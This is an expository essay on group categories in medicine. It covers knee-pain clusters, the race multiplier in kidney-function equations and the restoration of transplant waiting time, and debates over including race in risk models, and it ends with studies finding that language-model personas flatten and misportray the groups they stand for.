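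*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used k-means to sort 20,030 knee patients from one US health system into three clusters: older patients with severe damage on X-rays, younger patients with milder disease and often a past injury, and "pain-dominant" patients, whose pain is worse than their X-rays suggest. Black patients made up 54% of the pain-dominant cluster but only 29% of the older, severely damaged one.

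The clusters were very stable. When Alkhatatbeh and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the patients, the average agreement with the original clusters was 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Because the scores are evenly spread, this stability means that the algorithm divides the data in the same places each time, not that gaps separate the clusters.

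A second measure, the silhouette coefficient, compares people's distance from others in their own cluster with their distance from the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the clusters overlap. Here it was about 0.18, which indicates weak separation, and it hardly changed with four or five clusters instead of three. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues chose three partly because those clusters were easy to interpret.

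The pain-dominant cluster is also less surprising than it sounds. Two of the 12 inputs measured pain, and the scaling gave them more weight than all eight yes-or-no health indicators combined. An algorithm that sorts people largely by pain will produce a high-pain group. The study is good evidence that recorded pain and X-ray severity often don't match, and more often for Black patients, but weak evidence that there are three types of knee patient.

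Clusters like these could still become fixed categories. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues suggest that hospitals might use them in dashboards or to support triage, but warn against basing treatment on them alone before other health systems have validated them. They also suggest that identifying pain-dominant patients could prompt early referral for pain that originates in the nervous system, instead of repeated treatment of the joint.

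That suggestion relies on the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which a deep-learning model assigned in this dataset. If the grade misses physical signs of pain, especially in Black patients, as the 2021 network's results suggested, some patients would be placed in the pain-dominant cluster because the grade missed those signs. A hospital that treated the cluster as a type of person might then steer them away from surgery that could help. Its later records would show that pain-dominant patients seldom have surgery, which could make the category look more natural. No hospital is known to have done this, but it would be the same kind of feedback loop as the bank whose charges helped to cause the defaults it predicted.

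### Checking a subgroup that a search has found

If an analyst makes just 20 independent comparisons where no real differences exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The analyst can require stronger evidence from each comparison, but a more direct safeguard is to search for differences in one set of people and test whether they hold in another.

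Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, did this for PREVENT, the heart-risk equations described earlier. For each person in a US health survey, their method calculates how well PREVENT ranks similar people by risk, giving more weight to those most like that person. A second model is then used to identify which characteristics go with good or poor ranking. The method avoids dividing the data into tiny subgroups.

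Ren and colleagues used 70% of 17,748 people for the search and kept the other 30% for testing. They divided the test group into two halves, one where they expected PREVENT to do well and one where they expected it to do badly. The area under the curve was 0.88 in the first half. For the second they give both 0.78 and 0.73, but their confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.77 contains only the lower figure. They then applied the same rule to 355,122 people in UK Biobank, a British health study, where the figures were 0.76 and 0.71. That difference is a third to a half as large as the one in the American test group.

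They also ran their method on simulated data in which the characteristics it could search were pure noise. The results for the two halves it produced overlapped, as they should. A similar check would be useful for clustering, since an analyst can run k-means on data with no real groups and see how convincing the resulting clusters look.

The network for knee pain has passed more of these tests than the three clusters of knee patients. Its main results came from patients it had not trained on. The researchers also trained it on patients from four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average it accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. But all five sites belonged to the same study, and the researchers called for tests in independent populations.

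Even a difference that replicates can be misinterpreted. In another of Ren and colleagues' simulations, the risk model was exactly right for everyone, but their method still split people into halves with areas under the curve of 0.88 and 0.69. People in the half with the lower figure had middling values on the one measurement that predicted the outcome, where cases and non-cases overlap. Refitting the model would not help them, because only a new measurement could distinguish the cases from the non-cases.

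## Race adjustments in medical formulas

When a test cannot tell two patients apart, doctors may use an average for the group each belongs to. For about two decades, many US laboratories did this when estimating kidney function. They multiplied every Black patient's estimate by a fixed number, so each person's result included a group average.

### How the multiplier arose

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute. In adults under 60, it is normally above 90 millilitres, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly means giving the patient a tracer substance and timing how fast the body clears it, which is slow and expensive. Laboratories therefore estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less.

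Creatinine levels also depend on factors other than how well the kidneys filter, as Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) explain in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. More muscle, a high-protein diet or the antibiotic trimethoprim can raise them. Two people with the same GFR can therefore have different creatinine levels.

To build an equation, researchers measure creatinine and GFR in the same people and fit a regression, so the estimate is a conditional average. In 1999, researchers using data from a kidney diet trial called MDRD found that Black participants had higher creatinine than white participants with the same GFR, age and sex. Their equation multiplied Black patients' estimated GFR by about 1.21. Only 197 of the participants were Black, according to Poff's 2022 proposal for the US transplant network, *Establish OPTN Requirement for Race-Neutral Estimated Glomerular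 Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculations*. Study staff had assigned ethnicity by skin colour. The researchers suggested that Black people have more muscle on average, but Mohottige and colleagues object that the studies the researchers cited used unrepresentative samples and unvalidated measures of muscle.

In 2009 the CKD-EPI research group pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of them Black. Its regression predicted the logarithm of GFR from creatinine, age, sex and a variable that was 1 for Black participants and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient on that variable was about 0.148, which multiplies the predicted GFR by 1.159. Black participants' measured GFR was, on average, 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex.

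Multiplying all the estimates in a group by 1.159 spreads them out slightly, so the adjustment does not flatten differences within the group. Critics object that the equation applied the same correction to everyone in the group, whatever their muscle mass, diet or ancestry.

### An estimate of 18 becomes 20.9

US patients can join the kidney transplant list at any GFR, but adults start to earn waiting time only when their GFR is 20 or below or they begin dialysis. Waiting time strongly affects who is offered a kidney first. The multiplier raised a Black patient's estimate of 18 to 20.9. A Black patient who was not on dialysis and had an unadjusted estimate between 17.3 and 20 therefore earned no waiting time, while other patients with the same unadjusted estimate did.

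The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's sample *eGFR Patient Notification Letter* (2023) compares two 60-year-old men with the same creatinine level, 3.3. The man who is not Black qualifies with an estimate of 19.2, while the Black man's estimate of 23.3 disqualifies him. The example uses the older multiplier, but the newer one, 1.159, would also have put the Black man over the threshold, at 22.3.

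Whether 22.3 was wrong depends on facts the equation did not include. If the man resembled the average Black participant in the original studies, 22.3 was the better estimate, and his kidneys were working better than the other man's. If his body produced creatinine at the rate typical of the other participants, 19.2 was the better estimate, and he lost waiting time because of the multiplier.

Poff cites a study of one patient registry in which dropping the multiplier would have moved a third of Black patients with chronic kidney disease to a more severe stage. It would also have lowered 64 patients' estimated kidney function from above 20 to 20 or below. Nationally, dropping the multiplier would have classified about 981,000 more Black adults as having the disease, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*.

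### What the 2021 equation changed

Researchers could remove race by deleting the multiplier, so that Black patients' GFR is calculated the same way as everyone else's, or by fitting a new regression without race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, using 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error in each group, in GFR points.

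| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Refitting the equation without race shared the error between the groups but left the difference between them as large as simply deleting the race term did. Inker and colleagues also varied the proportion of Black participants in the data used to fit the equation, from none to all. This moved error from one group to the other without changing the difference. An equation without the group variable has to fall somewhere between the two groups' patterns, like the single line fitted to two kinds of pupil.

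For Black patients, the typical error stayed about the same size but changed direction. Overestimating kidney function can delay diagnosis and a place on the transplant waiting list, while underestimating it can lead to a needless diagnosis or to doctors withholding drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of white Americans, which is a reason to worry more about delay.

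These differences are small compared with the errors for individuals. With every creatinine equation, 10% to 15% of estimates in each group were off by more than 30%, or more than 6 points for someone with a true GFR of 20. Only 14 of the Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, so the comparison is weak evidence about accuracy near the transplant threshold.

The 2021 equation gives both men in the letter the same estimate, 20.6. The Black man's estimate falls from 22.3 but is still too high for him to qualify, and the other man no longer qualifies.

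A task force of US kidney organisations recommended the new equation in September 2021. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney testing in diabetes, reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation without the multiplier, citing the smaller number of Black people in Europe. This spares other patients the overestimate in the table but leaves Black patients with the largest error. The choice of formula can also reverse which group appears healthier. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that, in Amsterdam, the 2009 equation put average kidney function 3 to 5 points higher in residents of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin than in other residents. Without the race term, their average was about 9 to 10 points lower than that of other residents.

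### Giving back waiting time

The US transplant network banned race-based formulas in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required transplant programmes to restore waiting time to Black candidates whom the old formulas had held back, according to Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*. The programmes needed records of candidates' race to do this.

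HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received credit for a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025. The study it describes, by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, covered 181,314 candidates. When the policy began, transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and did not change significantly among others. Rates in both groups then declined slowly at the same pace. The study measures the effect of restoring lost waiting time, not the effect of the 2021 equation on new patients.

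Many eligible patients did not regain any waiting time. At one hospital, 109 of 274 eligible Black patients did, while 104 lacked the old laboratory results needed to show when they would have qualified (*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that getting onto the waiting list remains the main difficulty.

### A yes-or-no answer to a question about ancestry

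The calculators offered two answers, Black or not Black, with no option for people of mixed descent. They also treated the label "Black" as though it had one effect on the body, although its meaning varies between countries. The equations gave badly biased estimates in South Africa and Ghana, and the multiplier overestimated kidney function in two groups of Europeans with African ancestry. Mohottige and colleagues argue that this contradicts racial essentialism, because a fixed trait shared by all Black people should appear in Africa too. This is a good argument against a fixed trait, but it doesn't rule out a real difference among Americans that comes from diet, illness or the choice of study participants.

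Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, looked for the source of the racial difference in creatinine levels in a large US study of kidney patients. According to a summary by Rochman for the University of California, San Francisco, Black participants had creatinine levels 10.7% higher than others of the same age, sex and measured kidney function. Adjusting for muscle mass and many other factors did not remove the difference. When the researchers used genetic ancestry in place of race, each additional 10% of African ancestry was associated with 1.3% more creatinine.

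These results support both sides. They suggest that the old explanation about muscle was at best incomplete, and that the multiplier hid variation, since Black patients with 50% and 90% African ancestry would differ by about 5% on average. But they show that race carried information about creatinine that the other measurements did not. They do not establish a genetic cause, because in the United States ancestry is also linked to how people live and how others treat them.

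Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the race-based formula was the fair one because it led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. He adds that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis of kidney disease under the new formula. Inker and colleagues' results partly support him. Of the three equations in the table, the race-based one had the smallest difference between groups, though a difference remained.

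### Manski's argument from better decisions

In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, the economist Charles Manski (2022) argues more generally that leaving race out of risk predictions harms patients of every race. If doctors know the risk for each combination of recorded attributes, they can choose the best treatment for each. Leaving out race merges combinations that differ only by race, which can't improve those choices and makes them worse whenever the merged patients needed different treatment.

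Leaving race out of a risk formula can harm patients in more than one racial group. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a drug is worth taking only if a patient's risk of disease is above 10%. Among patients in their sixties, the risk is 14% in group A and 8% in group B. A formula without race estimates 11% for all of them, so everyone takes the drug, even though its burdens outweigh its benefits for group B. Among patients in their fifties, the risks are 12% and 6%. The formula estimates 9%, so nobody takes the drug, and group A misses a treatment worth having.

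Manski thinks it doesn't matter whether race is a biological or social category, or whether it causes the disease. Doctors ask about breast cancer in a patient's relatives without working out how much of the link is genetic and how much comes from a shared environment. He thinks anyone who would exclude race should explain why other predictive characteristics are acceptable, and why the social benefit of excluding it outweighs the harm to patients' care.

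The argument is valid under its assumptions, which include accurate predictions and doctors who act only for their patients' good. Manski also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another's. That is reasonable for a heart drug but false for a transplant list, where moving one patient up moves another down. A better GFR estimate is still useful there, but the proof no longer shows that everyone gains from it.

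### When the records are worse for one group

*Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2023) gives a reason to include race that does not depend on biological difference. If doctors record a risk factor less reliably for Black patients, the same entry on a form means different things for different groups. "No known family history" may be reassuring for a patient whose relatives had good medical care, but less so for one whose relatives never got a diagnosis.

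They tested this with colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 from the southeastern United States, more than two-thirds of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% vs. 4.4%). Yet 1.9% of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years, compared with 1.6% of white participants. White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of cancer than those who didn't, but there was no detectable difference among Black participants.

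Zink and colleagues then built two risk models from age, sex, screening history, habits and family history. One also included race and allowed the effect of family history to differ by race. Among people not used to fit the models, adding race barely improved how well Black participants were ranked by risk (the area under the curve rose from 0.608 to 0.611). It had a larger effect on the level of predicted risk, which was too low for Black participants in the race-blind model. Black participants made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the model that included race, so more of them might be offered screening. Unlike the kidney multiplier, which had made Black patients look healthier, this adjustment raised their predicted risk.

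But missing family histories probably explain only a small part of the result. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants had a family history but only 5.9% reported one. The unreported cases would then make up less than 3% of those with no known history. Even if each had a 74% higher risk, they would raise that group's average risk by only about 2%. In the model, Black participants without a known family history had 38% higher odds. Missing cases also would not stop a reported history from predicting cancer unless many of the reports were wrong. Race was therefore probably a proxy for other unmeasured differences too. Manski's view is that race should stay in the model anyway, but the argument that it corrects for poor records is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

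### How many decisions race would change

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), a group that includes the statistician Sharad Goel, asked how much patients gain when a formula uses race. They took established risk models that include race and treated their predictions as correct. To make race-free versions, they calculated each person's risk as if the person belonged to each racial group in turn, then averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of people with the same other risk factors.

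The race-free predictions were often very inaccurate for particular groups, underestimating, for example, Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer. But few decisions changed. In the table, one unit of net benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has or would develop the disease, minus the downsides of intervening. Both benefit columns are per 10,000 people.

| Decision | Same decision with or without race | Benefit of the race-free model | Extra benefit from adding race |
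|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000. The gains are small partly because the people whose decisions change are close to the threshold, where treatment and no treatment are almost equally good. In the example with a 10% threshold, a patient with a 12% risk loses little by missing the drug.

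Using race improves outcomes more when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could have statins, many of those turned away would have benefited substantially. Using race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 to a baseline of 533 for Black patients. Coots and colleagues give organ transplants as an example of such rationing, so the small gains in the table shouldn't be assumed to apply to the kidney transplant list. They also warn that adding race could make predictions worse if the apparent difference in risk comes from unequal diagnosis. That problem is less serious for the kidney equation, since researchers can check its estimates against direct measurements of GFR.

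Their calculation leaves out the harm critics fear most, which is that including race in a formula encourages doctors to think of racial differences as biological. Nobody in this debate has measured that harm, but if it is real, it would not have to be very large to outweigh an extra 2 units on 388.

### PREVENT and the search for better inputs

The PREVENT heart-risk equations replaced a 2013 calculator that asked for race. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen writes that the new equations consider a patient's kidney health and zip code, and draw on data from 6 million people. The old calculator relied on studies that enrolled patients between 1968 and 1990. In March 2026, new US guidelines made PREVENT the standard.

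Nolen suggests that the science became more accurate once race was removed, but PREVENT also changed the data, the other inputs and the age range, so its accuracy can't be credited to removing race. The kidney equation is a better test because Inker and colleagues refitted it to the same data with and without race. Leaving race out more than doubled the difference in error between groups.

The two Californian studies concluded that PREVENT worked well overall, but in Southern California even the version with extra measures hardly narrowed the gap in accuracy between Asian and white adults. A race term could reduce that gap, but a single term for "Asian" would give Koreans and Southeast Asians the same correction, although the basic equation's errors for the two groups were very different.

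Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine comes closer to settling the dispute over race in kidney function formulas. Cystatin C is a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both substances was more accurate than the race-free equation using creatinine alone, and its error differed less between Black and non-Black people. More than 90% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured value in both groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review of earlier tests, found that equations using both substances had the same average error, 1.8 points, for Black and non-Black people. However, the error estimate for Black people was imprecise, and the average included equations that still used race.

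Manski would have little objection to this, since he accepts that knowledge of patients' DNA and environments might make race irrelevant as a predictor. If a new measurement carries the same information as race, patients lose nothing when race is dropped. Zink similarly conceded to Madhusoodanan, in *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, that the adjustment might be unnecessary where family histories are reliable.

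Better inputs may still leave part of a racial gap unexplained, as they did for knee pain, and researchers need records of race to measure that part. Patients also need access to the new test. When Hsu and colleagues published their study, laboratories seldom ran cystatin C tests because they cost more and were not fully standardised, according to Kaiser Permanente. Their use has since grown, but when patients get only a creatinine test, the estimate of their kidney function still tends to be too low if they are Black and too high if they are not.

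## How language models answer for members of a group

Doctors know that the number from a kidney equation is an estimate, but a language model speaking for a group writes fluent first-person sentences, which are easier to mistake for testimony. Researchers get these answers by writing a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated attributes, such as a Black woman living in America. A model that answers survey questions this way in place of a person is called a synthetic respondent. Researchers and companies use synthetic respondents to try out questionnaires, test products and estimate public opinion because they are fast and cheap.

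A survey also shows how much people disagree, and a synthetic respondent that always gave its persona's conditional average would hide that.

### What members say and what outsiders imagine

Wang and colleagues, who applied the word "flattening" to language models, compared synthetic respondents with 3,200 people in the United States. They chose 16 identities covering race, gender, four combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered for themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and Wizard Vicuna) then gave 100 answers for each identity. The experiments ran in July and August 2023, so all four models are now old.

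Respondents answered in writing, in their own words. One question was about what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today. Others covered political issues such as immigration and gun regulation, or were annotation tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive.

The comparison separates flattening from misportrayal, in which a model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of the group more than members' own answers. A model that copied one typical member every time would flatten the group without misportraying it. Misportrayal could also occur alone, if a model reproduced the full range of outsiders' guesses.

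To compare free text, Wang and colleagues used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. They checked whether a model's answers were closer to the nearest answer from an outsider or the nearest one from a group member. They also used five other measures, based on shared words, average distances and a rating of each answer from 1 to 5. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity on each question.

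On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On the two political questions, they were closer to outsiders in 32 of the 48 comparisons for a non-binary person and 27 for a person with impaired vision, but only 15 for a White person. For example, when GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border.

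The result for White personas shows that misportrayal also affects groups that are not marginalised. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention being White, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others. But the 24 comparisons overlap, because all six measures use the same answers. For many identities, members and outsiders also gave similar answers, so it means little that a model's answers are closer to one group's than to the other's.

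The evidence for flattening was more consistent. Wang and colleagues measured variety by the share of unusual words and phrases in each answer, the average distance between answers, their total variance, and the number of different ratings from 1 to 5. For nearly every model, identity and measure, the model's answers varied less than those of the group's members. A set of 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically included only three of the five ratings. When answering as a non-binary person, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they", although one real participant used both "he" and "they".

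The ratings are the weakest of these measures, because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. The other three measures do not depend on ratings, and they lead to the same conclusion.

Wang and colleagues also raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, from the default of 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.4. GPT-4 matched people on only one measure, the share of unusual words, and only at 1.4. At that setting it was writing nonsense, which raised the share of unusual words.

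The results were weakest for annotation. When models judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote a complaint more positively, the persona made little difference to their answers, and Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal. The answers still varied less than people's. Even so, Wang and colleagues accept persona prompts for some of this work, such as labelling a dataset that would cost too much to label by hand.

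They also predicted that newer models would keep both faults as long as developers trained them to produce likely text. Later studies have tested the prediction about flattening.

### When the profile determines too much

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared language models' survey answers with those of the real people whose profiles the models were given. They drew 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each person with 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age, gender, education and health, and 21 ratings of how much the person cared about things like following rules or protecting nature. In October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions for each profile.

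They then predicted everyone's answers, human and synthetic, from the same 31 attributes. Much like the identity introduced earlier, this splits the variance into differences between profiles and differences among people with the same profile. The table shows averages over the 15 questions, relative to the variance in people's own answers. A total of 1 means that the answers varied as much as people's did.

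| Who answered | Variance the profile accounts for | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini and GPT-5-mini both exaggerated the differences between profiles and removed most of the differences that the profile does not explain. The profile accounts for about a fifth of the variance in people's answers, but about 70% of the variance in the two models' answers. A check of total variance alone would largely miss this problem in Gemini, which kept 87% of the human variance. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's did on two.

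Both models spread the profiles much further apart than the human averages are, which is a different fault from simple averaging. A model that gave the average human answer for each profile would have had a total variance of only about 0.19, and both models were well above that. Their answers did track the human averages, with correlations of 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers.

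An extreme case is the question of whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. The profile accounted for 0.228 units of variance in people's answers and about 1.22 in each model's, more than the total variance in people's answers. About two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's predictable variation came from a single attribute, how much the person cared about following rules. Many people follow rules and still want their children to question authority, and the model's answers underrepresented them.

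On other questions, the models' answers varied less than people's. When asked about their interest in politics, 33% of people chose "quite interested", but Gemini chose it for 80% of profiles and GPT-5-mini for 89%. A fifth of people said they were not at all interested, an answer the models chose about once in a thousand times.

These figures measure reliance on a whole profile, which is broader than race or gender. The profiles did not include race, and most of the attributes were personal values. In GPT-5-mini, values contributed 0.351 units of variance, compared with 0.072 in people. The nine personal facts, including age and gender, contributed 0.081, not much more than the 0.059 in people, and country contributed less than it does in people. Gemini relied much more on the nine facts, which contributed 0.221, but they also include income, education and health. The study therefore shows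 that synthetic respondents are too predictable from what the prompt says about them, but not that they reduce people to their gender or race.

Part of the models' reliance on values may come from how Suchecki and Florès wrote the prompt. They always listed the values last, just before the question, and did not test another order. They also told the models to play a "consumer", an odd role for answering questions about religion or immigration.

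Another objection is that people's survey answers partly reflect mistakes and passing moods, which no profile could predict. Suchecki and Florès calculated how much of this noise it would take to explain the gap between people and GPT-5-mini. For a typical question, more than three-quarters of the variance in people's answers would have to be noise, which is implausible.

### Fifteen questions, five dimensions

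Suchecki and Florès also measured how strongly the answers to the 15 questions were correlated. The effective number of dimensions ranges from 1, if one general attitude determines every answer, to 15, if the answers are unrelated. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

The number depends only on the correlations between questions. If r is the typical correlation between two of them (the square root of the average squared correlation), then

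effective dimensions = 15 / (1 + 14r²)

The typical correlation between answers to different questions, whether positive or negative, works out to about 0.20 in people, 0.38 in Gemini and 0.36 in GPT-5-mini. A real person who worries about climate change may hold almost any view on immigration or religion, but a synthetic respondent's views are easier to predict from one another. This narrowing can occur even when the answers to each individual question have a realistic spread.

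Synthetic respondents also did poorly at matching the answers of the real people whose profiles they were given. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. An ordinary regression using the same attributes reached 0.44, although it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, also found exaggerated differences in personality. They tested eight models with 1,144 personas of 26 attributes each. None of the models was a general-purpose system from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some attributes set a personality trait at a high, neutral or low level. On a standard questionnaire, Qwen3-32B's average scores for the high and low personas were 13.7 within-group standard deviations apart.

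Xiao and colleagues note that personality researchers call a gap of 2 between human groups "huge". That comparison is too harsh on the models, because the personas had opposite levels of the trait that the questionnaire measured. Sorting people by a normally distributed trait and comparing the top third with the bottom third would give a gap of about 4. Five of the eight models still exceeded 4, with gaps of 7.7 to 13.7.

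In the same models, a persona's political ideology had little effect on its moral judgments, accounting for at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings across 131 ethical scenarios. This is evidence that models don't always exaggerate group differences, but it doesn't show that their answers are realistic. On one socially sensitive scenario, Qwen3-32B's most conservative and most liberal personas both clustered on the neutral rating. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these scenarios, so it is unclear how large the political difference should have been.

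### Opinions in Singapore

Much more of the variation disappeared in a test where the personas left out people's values. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, gave GPT-5.4 the profiles of 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken part in the World Values Survey. Each profile listed 14 attributes, including age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and job. The model answered 30 times for each person, on eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as theft or divorce can be justified.

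The synthetic answers had, on average, 24% of the standard deviation of people's answers. Asking all the questions in a single prompt instead of a few at a time gave 23%. A question with 24% of the standard deviation has only about 6% of the variance.

The average hides large differences between questions. The table gives five examples from the version that asked a few questions at a time. Answers are on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

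| Question | People's average | Model's average | People's standard deviation | Model's standard deviation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 | 70% |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 | 43% |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Theft | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0% |

Eight of the 27 questions had no measurable spread. Seven were about serious wrongdoing, such as theft, terrorism and domestic violence, and the model always answered that the act was never justifiable. Most people agree, so a narrow range of answers is reasonable, and some of the people who answered differently may have misread the scale. The lack of spread on benefits fraud is harder to defend, because people in Singapore disagree about it considerably. Without the eight questions, the average share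 kept rises to about 34%, which is still low.

Answers about homosexuality kept far more of their spread than answers to any other question. Lam and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 identified it as the one moral issue still in dispute in Singapore. Alternatively, the personas' religion and age may have given the model more relevant information for this question than for the others, but nobody has tested either explanation.

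A more accurate average did not mean a more realistic spread. The model's average was 0.7 points too high on the death penalty and 1.7 points too high on homosexuality, but it kept only 21% of the standard deviation on the death penalty, compared with 70% on homosexuality. Someone who judged the model by its averages would trust it more on the death penalty, where it understated disagreement much more.

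In the Singapore study, GPT-5.4 flattened opinion far more than the two models in the European study, which kept 62% and 87% of the variance. The studies do not show why, because they used different models, questions and countries, and the European profiles were more detailed. Whether added detail restores realistic variety is a separate question. Both results are consistent with the prediction that flattening would persist in models newer than those of 2023.

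### Groups whose members sound more alike

Critics also charge that language models describe the members of some groups as more alike than the members of others, which psychologists and computer scientists call homogeneity bias. This differs from flattening, in which a model describes a group as less varied than it is. A model that halved the variation in every group would flatten them all without showing homogeneity bias.

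In an early study, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) found that ChatGPT portrayed socially subordinate groups as more homogeneous than dominant ones, a bias that earlier research had found in people. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise that work in *A Tale of Two Identities* and add a comparison with human writing. They asked 126 Americans six questions about their character, values, hopes and daily lives. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same questions under persona prompts, producing 9,072 texts.

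When the prompt gave only the persona's race, the models' texts for White personas were more varied in meaning than those for Black, Hispanic, Asian or Native American personas. Among the human participants, Hispanic people wrote the most varied answers, but the five groups differed little. The gap between the most and least varied groups was about five times as large in the models' texts as in people's. For every group, including White personas, the models' texts were less varied than those written by people in that group.

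The models' word choices also differed from people's. The models' Black personas often wrote about "resilience" and "community", their Native American personas about "ancestors" and "heritage", and their Hispanic personas about "abuela" (grandmother). People of every race mostly used ordinary words such as "work", "family" and "time". The models' tone was also more positive than people's, especially for Hispanic personas, and a positive tone can make a stereotype harder to notice.

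Some of this contrast comes from the design. The prompts told the models what race to be, while the survey asked people to describe themselves and did not single out race. A person who had just read "you are a Hispanic woman" might also have written more about being Hispanic. This doesn't explain why the models wrote more varied texts for White personas, whose prompts also stated their race. The racial words also did not disappear when the prompt added age, gender, job, nationality and relationship status. However, each of the five human groups had only 21 to 28 people.

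Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five openly available models take on personas from 15 combinations of race and gender. Self-descriptions by non-binary personas varied the least, and those by male personas were among the most varied. Self-descriptions also varied less for Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas than for those of other races. The models sometimes answered English prompts in another language when the persona was Hispanic, but almost never for other personas. The wording of the prompt changed the size of the differences between groups. These results are evidence of homogeneity bias, but the study had no human self-descriptions for comparison, so it can't show how far each persona's self-descriptions differ from those of the real group.

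Models also include some parts of a persona more often than others. In self-introductions by Xiao and colleagues' personas, the eight models mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. Real people may not mention their class either, but a reader of these introductions would see a population mixed by gender and nationality, with little visible variation in class.

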